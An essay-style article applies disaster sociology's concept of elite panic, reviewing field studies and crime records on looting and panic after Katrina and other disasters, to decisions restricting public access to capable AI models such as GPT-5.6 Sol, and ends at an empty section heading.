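# Elite panic and assumptions about public malice in AI access policy

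## Elite panic and the question it raises about AI access

Elite panic is a term from the sociology of disasters for three relations between people in authority and panic: they may fear it in the public, cause it, or panic themselves. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) set out these relations after decades of fieldwork had found that people in disasters mostly help one another, while many officials still expected stampedes and theft. Developers and governments now decide who may use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of their decisions suggest that they expect the worst of the public. It is less clear whether they are repeating the officials' mistake.

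Two decisions illustrate the resemblance. On 31 August 2005, two days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered 1,500 police officers to leave search-and-rescue work and stop looters, according to CBS News' *New Orleans Fights To Stop Looting*. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Everyone else got access about two weeks later.

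In each case, people in authority kept something useful from many people because of what a smaller number might do. Flooded residents lost rescuers. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that this sort of government process keeps its best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

The two cases differ in severity, though, since waiting two weeks for new software is far less serious than spending two nights on a roof. The looters Nagin feared were flood survivors, whereas Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that security officials and executives worry about foreign spies, cybercriminals and rogue insiders. Officials also feared that a skilled intruder with a strong enough model might threaten critical computer networks, a much greater harm than emptying a shop. That fear could be sound even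 if practically everyone who wants to use GPT-5.6 is harmless.

A disaster myth is a widely held belief about behaviour in disasters, such as mass panic or general looting, that field research contradicts. Calling general looting a myth doesn't mean that looting never happens, and there was some in New Orleans. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) argues that these beliefs do practical damage, because officials who hold them send police to guard property when survivors need direct help, and hold back warnings for fear of frightening people. It also describes how the looting myth sustains itself. Reporters announce that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting, no looting follows, and the Guard gets the credit, although there would probably have been little looting anyway. *Scrap the Myth of Panic* (Greer, 2021) finds the same temptation to claim credit in the handling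 of Covid-19, because panic is so rare that leaders can easily say they prevented it.

An AI developer could fall into the same circular reasoning. If a model has strict safeguards and nobody builds a weapon with it, the safeguards may have worked, or hardly anyone may have wanted to try, and the developer can't tell which from the lack of weapons alone.

Clarke and Chess make a modest claim, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". A more sweeping version circulates in popular writing. In an interview that the security expert Bruce Schneier excerpted in *Elite Panic* (2013), the writer Rebecca Solnit says that elites tend to believe human nature is selfish and monstrous, and suggests that they may be describing their own. That theory about the character of powerful people is much harder to test than the narrower question of whether particular officials and companies have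 misjudged particular members of the public.

### How people reach a model, and where access can stop

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that developers adjust by training. An access restriction is any rule that limits who may use a model or which of its functions they may use. What such a rule can achieve depends on whose computers hold the weights.

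Most people use AI models through a chat app or web page such as ChatGPT, where the developer can intervene in every exchange. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited help with hacking. Separate programs called classifiers check an answer as the model produces it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's account. As a last resort, the developer can shut down the product. Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* recounts how Google disabled consumer access to its model Gemma the day after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented defamatory stories about her.

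Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests to the AI developer's machines. The same checks can run there, and the AI developer can cut off a customer's account. But a business may serve thousands of its own users through one account, so the AI developer may know little about them. OpenAI says it is working with business customers on access that varies with the risk posed by the customer, the user or the task.

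Trusted access programmes give named, vetted people or organisations capabilities that the general public cannot get. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached its first customers this way, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also obtain versions with relaxed safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in the same week the government let Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, restore access to its Mythos 5 model for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Ordinary users, meaning members of the public with no special vetting, credentials or institutional backing, do not get this access.

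The remaining way to get access is to download the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download, so its developer can no longer control or withdraw its use. The classifiers and account reviews run on the developer's computers and don't cover downloaded copies. Refusals trained into the model remain in those copies, but a person with the file and some skill can train them away. The developer's most important decision about access therefore comes before release. Google, for example, could close its own consumer service without affecting copies of its open-weight model Gemma on other people's machines.

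These routes matter for the comparison with disasters because they involve different judgements about people. A refusal can depend on a single request and leave the rest of the user's work unaffected. Admission to a vetted programme depends on who the person is, and everyone outside it is treated as unproven, though not as a criminal. A developer deciding whether to release weights makes one decision for everyone who might download them. A developer who withholds weights can still release them later, but one who has released them cannot take them back from people who misuse them.

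### What a restriction can rest on

A prior about users is the share of users a policy-maker assumes to have harmful intent before looking at evidence. Inferring a high prior from a severe restriction is often a mistake, because the restriction can rest on any of the following claims, alone or in combination.

- **Prevalence claim:** harmful intent is common among users. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, came close to the disaster version when CBS News quoted the remark that disasters like Katrina "often bring out the worst in people"; an AI version would be that most people who ask a chatbot about poisons mean to use one.
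- **Severity claim:** harmful intent is rare, but one success could be catastrophic. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the debate over AI risk, records an argument of this type: a few outlying people want to cause as much harm as possible, AI makes the means cheaper and easier to get, and so those few become able to cause a catastrophe.
- **Sorting claim:** nobody can tell harmful users from harmless ones in time, so a rule must restrict them all. OpenAI makes a mild version of it in warning that safeguards may block legitimate security work, since defence and attack "can initially look similar".

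Only the prevalence claim directly resembles the looting myth, which is a belief about how many people will behave badly. Sociologists could refute that myth by going to disasters and observing how people behaved. No official or developer appears to have publicly made the equivalent claim about AI users. Some may still believe it, but a critic who accuses them of it has to show it from their actions.

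Someone who makes a severity claim can accept all the field research on disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a model and a policy-maker assumes one in a million of them is malicious. That would be 100 people. Whether they justify a restriction depends on what they could do with the model that they could not do without it. The good character of the other 99,999,900 users doesn't settle that question, but it does matter in weighing the restriction's burden, which falls on them.

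A severity claim may still be false, and one can challenge it by examining the model. When the US government forced another Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market in June 2026, Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on it. ABC News reported that he found no risks that other publicly available models did not already present. His objection does not depend on whether the public is trustworthy. If he was right, the officials misjudged a piece of software. That might still be elite panic in Clarke and Chess's sense of people in authority panicking themselves, but it would not be a disaster myth about the public.

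The prevalence claim can also return in estimates of the danger from rare attackers, since any such estimate includes a guess at how many there are. Officials who once overestimated the number of looters might overestimate the number of would-be poisoners too. One in a million and one in a thousand are both "rare", yet in the example above they differ by 99,900 people. Disaster research gives some reason to ask where such a number came from, but it cannot provide the right one.

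The severity of a possible harm does not justify restricting everybody, either. If dangerous users were easy to recognise, a developer could exclude only them. Restricting everyone also depends on the claim that developers cannot reliably tell dangerous users from others, which is a matter of degree. OpenAI reviews accounts across many conversations because a persistent attacker and a professional tester may look alike in one exchange but quite different over fifty. Under trusted access, the developer selects some people with good credentials instead of trying to identify the malicious. A self-taught security researcher with no employer to vouch for them may feel they are under suspicion, even though the policy does not require believing that such people are usually criminals.

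According to its publisher's description, Clarke's *Worst Cases* finds fear and dread too rare, and holds that the public will take catastrophes as seriously as it should only when it has more substantial information and more credible warnings. A defender of AI restrictions could cite the first point, but the second counts against the habit of managing dangers without informing the public.

### Malice, carelessness and gullibility

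So far this section has discussed the assumption that the public is malicious, but much writing about AI and the public concerns carelessness or gullibility instead. A malicious user asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's computers, a careless one relies on its advice in a medical emergency without checking, and a gullible one believes a fake video of a politician. Evidence about any one of these faults is little help in judging the others, since kind and honest people can still be fooled.

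*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, makes the same distinction between malice and other risks. It lists malicious actors and misuse under one heading and overreliance and unsafe use under another, though the second covers both careless use and misplaced trust. These risks also need different remedies. An identity check may deter a criminal but does nothing for a person who trusts a chatbot too much, whom a warning label might help. The Gemma case shows how easily the two kinds of risk are confused. The senator complained that the model produced falsehoods, and the outcome was that consumers lost access to it.

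Disaster officials also accused the public of more than one thing. They expected looting, which assumes malice, and they expected panic, which assumes that people will lose their heads and is closer to a charge of weakness. Expecting panic leads officials to withhold information more than to send in troops.

### Existing work on elite panic and AI

No published work appears to apply research on elite panic to rules about who may use AI models. The comparison is an inference from the separate writings of disaster sociologists and AI developers, and neither group has endorsed it.

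The closest uses of the term concern public gullibility. In UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024), Jacob Mchangama, who directs a free-speech research centre, describes fear of AI-made falsehoods as the digital age's third wave of elite panic, after the alarms over Russian interference in 2016 and over Covid-19. He says the gatekeepers consider the public "too fickle and unlearned" to receive information unsupervised. Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff make the same argument in a book excerpt, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (2026), and say that European leaders' warnings of democratic disaster in the 2024 elections did not come true. Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* also compares the alarm to older fears of giving "average people" a voice. These arguments are about what people read and believe, so even if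 they are entirely right, they don't establish what people would do with a tool for finding software flaws.

Other writers approach the subject through concerns about power. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, compares today's fear of AI with that of the novelist H. G. Wells, who feared both new weapons and democracy and thought the common man "a violent fool in social and public affairs". Wells was at least accusing the public of violence. Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, addresses access directly, arguing that licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail and could concentrate power. That argument does not depend on any view about how common bad intentions are.

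*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) offers a more useful parallel, although it too is about credulity, here the credulity of people who find a relationship or a meaning in their conversations with AI. It argues that some governance treats whole populations of such users as if something were wrong with them. On this account, the people responsible need not feel contempt for anyone; they are thinking about what happens if someone is harmed and their institution did nothing. A mayor who sends police after looters may reason the same way, as may a company that delays a model. The paper acknowledges the obvious objection that this may simply be ordinary governance under uncertainty.

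*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies the sociology of moral panics to AI and raises an objection to the whole comparison. Classic moral panics stigmatise a marginal group. With AI, the paper argues, the object of fear is an exaggerated picture of a commercial software product, and the heads and investors of the companies that make it raise the loudest alarm. If so, the public is not the target. But an access rule still has to specify who may use the software, and someone has to decide what to assume about everyone else.

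## What people did in disasters: field studies and crime records

The research that contradicts disaster myths began as preparation for nuclear war. Around 1950 the American government wanted to know whether civilians would panic or lose heart after an atomic attack. Peacetime disasters were the closest equivalent social scientists could observe, so federal agencies paid them to study those. The main project ran from 1950 to 1954 at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, and sociologists soon dominated it. Some evidence already existed. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose researchers studied German and Japanese cities after Second World War air raids and recorded terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

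Evidence about a disaster disappears quickly, so field teams try to arrive while people are still in the shelters. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) describes one such trip. The Disaster Research Center, co-founded by the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli and now at the University of Delaware, sent eight researchers to the Gulf Coast in late September 2005. Three of them concentrated on Louisiana. They took photographs and video, collected memos, maps and command charts, and interviewed 64 evacuees, volunteers, police officers and relief officials. They picked people who seemed likely to know something, then asked them whom else to see. This is a good way to learn what happened in a particular shelter or police station, but a poor way to learn how often something happened across a city, because the interviewees are not a random sample.

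After tornadoes hit Arkansas in 1952, the Chicago centre's interviewers found that 58% of people in the stricken areas had heard stories of looting, while 9% had lost property that they thought looters might have taken. The wind probably carried off some of that property. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (Milsten, Kang and Nemeth, 2024), a review by three emergency physicians, reports the survey figures.

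By the 1960s the researchers had a consistent account. As Tierney and colleagues summarise it, residents did much of the searching and rescuing themselves and suspended old quarrels. They also kept one another in line, so there was less deviant behaviour than in normal times. The sociologist Charles Fritz called this a "therapeutic community". Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, sets out the explanations that Fritz, Quarantelli and their colleague Russell Dynes gave. A disaster comes from outside the community and everyone can see what it is, so people readily agree on what to do first. Visible suffering moves them to help. Differences of status matter less for a while, and everyday worries recede.

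Disaster sociologists found that certain situations lead people to cooperate, which is a narrower finding than that people are good. Hardly any of the conditions they thought caused this cooperation apply to a person alone with a chatbot, who usually faces no common danger and sees nobody suffering. If they were right about the causes, their findings do not transfer easily to AI users.

### What counts as panic

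Survivors and officials use the word "panic" for almost any strong reaction. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, finds two main definitions in the research literature. The older one defines panic as extreme and groundless fear. The other defines it as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. People seem to flee this way only when they think they can still escape. Those who see no way out, such as people trapped in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine, do not panic.

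Being terrified of a real fire therefore isn't panic under either definition, and neither is running away, if running is sensible and the runner doesn't trample anyone. Clarke's example is the people who ran from the collapsing World Trade Center towers in 2001, whose fear wasn't excessive.

Officials also describe even milder behaviour as panic. Tierney and colleagues describe an "evacuation shadow", in which people outside the official danger zone also leave because they are cautious or don't trust the warnings. Researchers first documented it after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and it appeared again before Hurricane Rita in 2005. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, many Americans looked for information. People ordinarily ask questions when they are worried, though doing so can spread rumours and make work for officials.

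The sociologist Norris Johnson studied the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. According to Clarke's account of the study, roughly 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, and most of them lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, some pushed and some jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people ahead of them or overpower the weak. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

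The strict definition of panic arguably makes it rare by excluding the screaming and pushing that most people mean by the word. But officials who hold back a warning do so because they expect people to hurt themselves or one another, and Johnson looked for that behaviour and found very little of it.

Reports of panic can also be false. Quarantelli describes a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the story at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

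No one can say exactly how rare panic is. Quarantelli told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances". Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical proof. Still, finding so few cases in so many studies is good evidence that panic is rare.

### Riots, disasters and St. Croix

Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, argues that looting after disasters differs fundamentally from looting in riots. People who have seen film of riots may expect the two to look the same. In the American riots of the late 1960s, local residents looted openly and together, chose their targets, and had their neighbours' support. After a typical disaster, there may be no looting at all. When there is, a few individuals, mostly outsiders, loot furtively, and the community condemns them. Some have been members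 of the security forces brought in to prevent looting. Looters in disasters often take things of little value as souvenirs.

Quarantelli also reports that crime as a whole falls during disasters, in both reports to the police and arrests. He argues that the police being busy might explain fewer parking fines but not a drop in nearly every kind of offence, and that surveys of residents don't show a sudden rise in victims either.

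Popular versions of these claims often omit their limits. The claims cover only the emergency period, and only in "Western type societies". Fraud comes later, sometimes on a large scale, when people file false claims and contractors take money for repairs they never make. Quarantelli adds that where theft was already common, it may continue, and observers may then blame the disaster for it.

The accepted exception is St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, where residents looted after Hurricane Hugo in September 1989. Quarantelli compares the scale and manner of the looting to a riot. The Los Angeles Times' *St. Croix Chaos Subsides as U.S. Troops Arrive* described three days of pillaging and violence, which seemed to ease after federal agents and planeloads of armed troops landed.

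Quarantelli attributes it to a very unusual combination of social circumstances. Milsten and colleagues list those that Quarantelli and others have proposed: the storm wrecked more than 90% of homes and infrastructure, local officials were ineffective, victims lost hope, crime and class inequality were already high, and the police were corrupt. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the event, and one island's experience can't show which of the five conditions mattered.

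A roughly comparable case came in 2017, when Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck the same islands less than two weeks apart. Help was slow again, and electricity took two to three months to return. News reports described looters with machetes. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 people two months after Maria, among them 30 households and 15 police officers. No household had been burgled or knew a neighbour who had, and many described neighbours helping. The officers knew of no burgled homes or looted businesses.

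According to crime records, however, reported burglaries on the islands spiked for four months after the storms and then fell sharply. Louis-Charles and colleagues suspect that people were taking what they needed until aid arrived. A sample of only thirty households could also easily have missed a rise in the share of burgled homes from one in a hundred to two. And the governor had imposed a curfew and called out the National Guard, both of which may have contributed to the calm that interviewees described.

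### The challenge from criminology

Criminologists have based their case on police records of this kind. Few American states treat looting as a separate offence, so criminologists usually count burglaries instead. Frailing (2016), in *Understanding crime in communities after disaster*, explains that the legal definition of burglary, entering a building with intent to commit a crime, is fairly standard, so researchers can compare different places, and ordinary periods with disaster periods.

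Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, compared burglary rates in New Orleans around Hurricane Katrina with those around the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. The rates in the month before Katrina and the month after were both significantly higher than those around the earlier storms. Because the rate was already high before Katrina, part of the difference reflects how New Orleans had changed over several decades. Frailing and Harper give a similar explanation, citing lost population, high unemployment and the replacement of well-paid manufacturing jobs by low-wage work in hotels and restaurants.

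The change from the month before Katrina to the month after is more informative. The security company Pinkerton, citing Frailing and Harper in a blog post, reports that burglary rose by almost 200%, which would mean it nearly tripled.

In 2020 Frailing and Harper extended the work to several recent disasters in *Examining Postdisaster Behavior Through a Criminological Lens*, and found short-term increases in burglary after a number of them. Their *More Evidence and Future Considerations for a Criminology of Disaster* gives further examples. Houston had more burglaries in the week Hurricane Harvey hit in 2017 than in the same week of the previous two years. San Juan, in Puerto Rico, had more murders, robberies, assaults and burglaries in September 2017, when Hurricane Maria struck, than in September 2018. The Houston comparison is reasonable, but the San Juan one is weak because comparing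 September 2017 with the following year cannot show that crime rose when the storm came.

A common explanation for such increases is routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to guard that target. An evacuation removes residents who could guard their homes. *Crime fluctuations in response to hurricane evacuations* (Linning and Silver, 2021) cites a study of Hurricane Rita in Houston that found burglary surged before the storm, apparently because residents had left.

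Burglary rates can rise after a disaster without any change in people's character, because a few practised burglars can break into many homes in an empty suburb. A police sergeant in Slidell, near New Orleans, told Barsky and colleagues that some of the looters there had prior arrest records. Burglary figures measure the number of crimes rather than the number of people committing them, so Frailing and Harper could be right about burglary and the sociologists right about the public. Similarly, a rise in AI-assisted crime would not by itself show that bad intentions had become more common among users.

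Some crimes, such as domestic violence, hardly figured in the older argument, though they can happen among neighbours who are generous to one another. Van Brown reports that requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz rose by 50% after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, and that calls for help with domestic violence rose by the same proportion after Hurricane Andrew.

### Studies of thousands of disasters

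Studying many disasters together is one way to get past disputes over individual storms. *Individual and community behavioral responses to natural disasters*, by Berrebi, Karlinsky and Yonah, used American county records of crime, charitable giving and natural hazards. The data covered more than 10,000 disasters between 2004 and 2015, according to their university's summary, *The effect of natural disasters on charitable and criminal activity* (2021). Crime fell in the communities that disasters hit and often rose in the areas around them. Donations also fell in the affected communities and rose nearby.

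This supports the older sociology, with two complications. If crime falls in the stricken county but rises in neighbouring counties, some of it may only have moved. Donations also fell, so mutual aid does not show up in every measure. People who share food with their neighbours may give less to charity because they fear for their own resources, which is roughly the explanation Berrebi and colleagues propose.

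Delos Santos, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of (Violent) Crime*, argue that annual crime totals hide what happens in the first weeks. They compared crime rates just before and just after each hazard to find sudden jumps or changes in trend. Their weekly data covered 93,274 events, and they repeated the analysis by fortnight, month and quarter. Winter weather was associated with less crime and severe thunderstorms with more. Some increases, such as those after hail and tornadoes, appeared over short periods but not over longer ones, where crime tended to fall. They fitted so many models that chance alone would produce some of their nearly 200 statistically significant results, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single coefficient.

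A fact sheet from the same project, by Jevtic, Gall and colleagues, in *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Crime*, covers hazards from 1991 to 2018 that caused at least $1,000 of damage. Crime tended to rise after hazards that caused between $15 million and $55 million of direct property damage but not after catastrophic ones, which does not fit the expectation that order collapses as destruction grows.

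It also seems to conflict with Ghosh's *Do Storms Bring Crime?*, which estimates that major hurricanes raise property crime in American counties by 8.5% over the following decade, while minor ones have little effect. The two results may be compatible, because a county can come through the emergency peacefully and then suffer years of lost jobs and damaged neighbourhoods.

*Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters* (Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari, 2025) is a systematic review that searched six main databases, found 2,467 records and kept 8. Its themes were socioeconomic status, social capital, the media and the prevention of looting. These concern why looting happens and what to do about it, so the review does not estimate how often it happens.

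### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether crime is measured by count or by rate. Suppose a city of 400,000 people has 400 burglaries in an ordinary month, or one for every 1,000 residents. A storm drives out nine residents in ten, and the next month there are 200 burglaries. Burglaries have halved, and so has the average building's chance of a break-in, but the burglary rate has risen fivefold because only 40,000 people remain. Van Brown reports both a higher murder rate in New Orleans in 2005 and a drop in murders, which is possible only if the population used in the calculation fell by a larger percentage than the number of murders.

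By 28 September 2005, police had recorded 237 arrests at a temporary jail for looters in New Orleans. Barsky and colleagues compared this figure with the city's 2004 average of 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day and suggested that crime had fallen. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because police never make an arrest for every theft and most of the potential thieves and victims had left town. The team does warn about the quality of the records.

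Crime records from New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina were unreliable. Milsten and colleagues note that emergency telephone operators left their posts as the water rose around their building. Van Brown describes how officers filed nearly half of the city's looting complaints under the code "21K", which meant lost or stolen property, with a K for Katrina. Nobody can now separate the thefts in those complaints from the property lost in the flood.

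People also disagreed about what counted as looting. An Amtrak police officer at the temporary jail guessed that 75% of those who took goods took things they needed to survive, while one evacuee guessed that 80% took luxuries. Some people who admitted taking things, or knew someone who had, told Barsky and colleagues that the goods went to help others survive. In *Disaster mythology*, Constable (2008) argues that there was probably no looting "in the traditional sense" in New Orleans, on the grounds that the media mostly repeated second-hand accounts. The 237 arrests make that hard to believe, but careful researchers can still reach very different totals from such records.

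The large studies don't depend on one city's files, but they provide little evidence about the worst disasters. The disasters that Berrebi and colleagues studied killed about 8,300 people in total, an average of less than one per disaster, so the typical event was nothing like Katrina. Delos Santos and colleagues left out any hazard that had another within five time periods of it, which would exclude Katrina wherever Rita also did damage a few weeks later. They also removed crimes committed during the hazard itself, which is part of the period Quarantelli's claims cover. An average over thousands of storms can therefore be quite accurate without showing what happened in an extreme case like St. Croix.

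### When disasters do bring crime

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Frailing, who has extensively documented crime after disasters, writes that people "largely pull together" and that antisocial behaviour is not the norm. Quarantelli accepted that St. Croix was an exception. Milsten and colleagues write that after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, there were reports of looting and of robberies at homes and shops, but recorded crime in the affected areas fell by 18.2% from the previous year, compared with 6.6% nationally. The two sides still disagree about which conditions make a disaster an exception.

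Van Brown argues that people already under long strain are more likely to respond to a disaster with anger and crime. During the July 1977 blackout in New York, people looted and set fires, and police made more than 3,700 arrests. The city had come close to bankruptcy two years earlier, its poverty rate was rising (from 14.5% in 1969 to 20.2% in 1979), and investigators had exposed corruption in its police force. New Orleans in 2005 was also poor and unequal, with a distrusted police force and a high murder rate. Milsten and colleagues provide some support from Chile, where they report looting and violence after the 2010 earthquake in Concepción, whose residents had little trust in one another, but much less of both in regions with stronger social ties.

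But Van Brown chose two disasters because crime occurred in them, so the study cannot show how many strained cities stay peaceful. New York's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 brought no widespread crime, although Van Brown acknowledges that there was poverty then too, so poverty alone evidently isn't enough to cause it. Van Brown suggests that the strains combined differently in 1977, and admits that the exact relationship between earlier crime and crime in a disaster is hard to determine.

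## What officials believed and did: surveys and case studies

Officials have to act in a disaster long before burglary counts are available, so they rely on what they see, what others tell them and what they already expect of people. Clarke and Chess asked how panic relates to people in power, because almost everyone who alleges panic attributes it to the general public.

In the first of their three relations between elites and panic, elites fear that the public will panic, as when a governor delays a warning because people might stampede. In the second, elites cause panic when their words or orders frighten people who would otherwise have stayed calm. In the third, elites panic themselves, and alarm drives their decisions.

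Clarke and Chess drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which contaminated letters killed five people in the United States. O'Neill, Calia and colleagues, including Clarke and Chess, studied how false reports of anthrax infections reached the news in one New Jersey town soon after a real infection at a nearby postal facility. They found that organisations had failed to make public health practice routine. An organisation can alarm the public in this way even if nobody in it is frightened. Such cases show that the three relations occur, but not how often, so "evocative" is a fair word for the argument.

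The sociologist Kathleen Tierney describes elite panic more harshly, as fear of social disorder; fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants; an obsession with looting and property crime; a willingness to use deadly force; and action based on rumour. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, Mayor Eugene Schmitz authorised deadly force against looters. After the Alaska earthquake of 1964, police in Anchorage suspended search and rescue and hastily deputised residents to guard against crime. Both decisions are on record, but it is much harder to establish whether either came from fear of the poor.

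In her popular account of elite panic, Solnit says that elites think human nature is monstrous. In the interview that Schneier excerpted, she also says that they have feared urban uprisings since the 19th century, and calls this "a valid fear". Her example is Mexico City, where the 1985 earthquake turned many people against the one-party system. On this account, officials may be right that citizens who organise their own rescue are a political threat. Better information about looting would correct a mistaken official but would not change the mind of one who was protecting a position.

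### Rumour and response in New Orleans

On the Wednesday that New Orleans mayor Nagin pulled 1,500 police officers off rescue work, he also estimated that at least hundreds of residents, and probably thousands, had died. The Los Angeles Times' *New Orleans Death Toll May Soar; Survivors Desperate; Looters Brazen* reported that the 1,500 officers were nearly the whole department. JURIST's *New Orleans mayor declares "martial law", pulls police from rescues* (2005) reported that Nagin declared "martial law" and told officers to do "whatever it takes", saying that they could disregard civil rights when stopping looters.

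Nagin doesn't fit Solnit's description very well, because he evidently sympathised with the looters even though he diverted rescuers to stop them. He told reporters that hunger had set off the looting, and that "you can't really argue with that too much", according to CBS News. The stated reason for his order was that looters were getting close to hotels and hospitals.

The worst claims concerned the Superdome stadium and the Convention Center, where tens of thousands of people were waiting for buses. Nagin told the television host Oprah Winfrey that "hundreds of armed gang members" were raping and murdering in the Superdome. The police superintendent, Eddie Compass, said babies were being raped there. A US House committee examined these claims in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). Six people had died in the Superdome, none through crime. Searches of the 25,000 to 30,000 people who entered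 had turned up 50 weapons. A newspaper had reported 30 to 40 bodies in a freezer at the Convention Center, but recovery teams found four bodies in the whole building. Nobody found a bullet hole in any of the helicopters that had supposedly come under fire, and officials later said much of the gunfire came from trapped people trying to attract rescuers.

A Senate committee reached more mixed conclusions in a chapter titled *Public Safety and Security*. It confirmed only one attempted violent crime at the Superdome, an assault on a young woman, but described the disorder in the city as "lesser, but still serious". Sixty police responded to what a senior officer recalled as "three hours of mayhem" on Canal Street, the main shopping street. Captain Jeff Winn told House investigators that he had seen muzzle flashes at the Convention Center. He thought crimes there had gone unreported because it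 was dangerous and the witnesses later scattered.

The evidence against the murder stories is strong because investigators could count bodies, but the evidence against the rape stories is weaker. National Guard officials said they could find no victim or witness willing to give a first-hand account of a rape, but someone attacked in a dark stadium and then bused to another state might well not have reported it.

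The false stories affected both relief workers and evacuees. The House committee heard that 1,000 employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) turned back on 31 August because of security fears. Lorry drivers carrying food and water refused to enter without military escorts, which took guardsmen away from relief work. Evacuees in the Superdome heard the reports on their radios and grew more anxious. One man told Barsky and colleagues that news of looting had made him stay in his flooded apartment until police forced him out. This is good evidence for the claim that elites can cause fear, although journalists also spread many of the rumours.

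Whether the officials panicked is less clear. Disaster sociologists don't call it panic when the public flees a danger it has good reason to believe in. By the same standard, FEMA staff who turned back from a city reportedly full of armed gangs were being cautious on bad information. Nagin is harder to excuse, since a mayor has a duty to check a story before repeating it on television. But the flood had knocked out police communications, and he later testified that the city spent far too much time managing rumours.

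By 13 September more than 72,000 troops had deployed for Hurricane Katrina, the most for any natural disaster in American history, according to figures that Tierney and colleagues collected. Governor Blanco warned that guardsmen back from Iraq had M-16s that were "locked and loaded". Soldiers broke down doors to look for survivors, and sheriff's deputies had orders to handcuff residents who refused to leave. When 1,000 military police took over the Convention Center, an officer explained that a smaller force might have been challenged, but the Guard told the House committee that it met no resistance.

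Police shot 11 civilians in the days after Hurricane Katrina. Current and former officers said an order to shoot looters had circulated, and some said they had refused to carry it out. Police Magazine's *Katrina* (2010) reports that it remained unclear who gave the order, or whether any of the officers who fired had heard it. The shootings therefore can't be confidently attributed to the rumours.

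Tierney and colleagues argue that moving police from rescue to law enforcement directly affected stranded people's chances of survival. That is very plausible, though nobody knows how many people died as a result. They also think curfews probably stopped neighbours from helping one another. Suspicion fell unevenly. Reporters focused on young black men, and widely circulated photographs had captions that described African Americans as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them.

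### Who gets the credit for calm

Katrina also shows how hard it is to avoid the circular argument that an absence of looting proves troops prevented it. The House committee wrote that law and order returned as police moved from search and rescue to law enforcement and as the National Guard and others reinforced them. But state police officials told the same committee that major looting was generally limited to the Canal Street area and had ended by Tuesday 30 August. Nagin did not give the order until Wednesday evening. If the state police were right, the order did not end the major looting, although it may have prevented more.

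Two officials gave the committee different explanations for the calm in Pearl River County, Mississippi. The county's emergency director said that security problems largely disappeared once people received some food, ice and water. FEMA's coordinating officer for the state credited a "massive National Guard presence". The supplies and the Guard arrived within days of each other, so either official could be right, or both.

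In Slidell, near New Orleans, police had made only five or six arrests for looting, yet a sergeant told Barsky and colleagues that officers patrolled constantly, "giving off a vibe of intimidation". The patrols may have deterred looting, or there may have been little to deter.

Testing whether troops prevent looting would require comparing similar towns with and without them, and commanders don't assign troops at random. Alabama had almost no looting, but officials there pointed out that the storm had done less damage and that the police could still function. A New Orleans law enforcement official told Barsky and colleagues that looting was low in the first week and spiked when the city reopened to residents, by which time soldiers were everywhere. That account counts against the belief that troops prevent looting, but an Amtrak police officer told the researchers that most looting happened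 in the first week.

The troops may have been useful even if the rumours were false. Once drivers were too frightened to deliver water, an armed escort got it delivered. Officials who had helped spread the fear could then point to a real need for soldiers.

### Keeping bad news from the public

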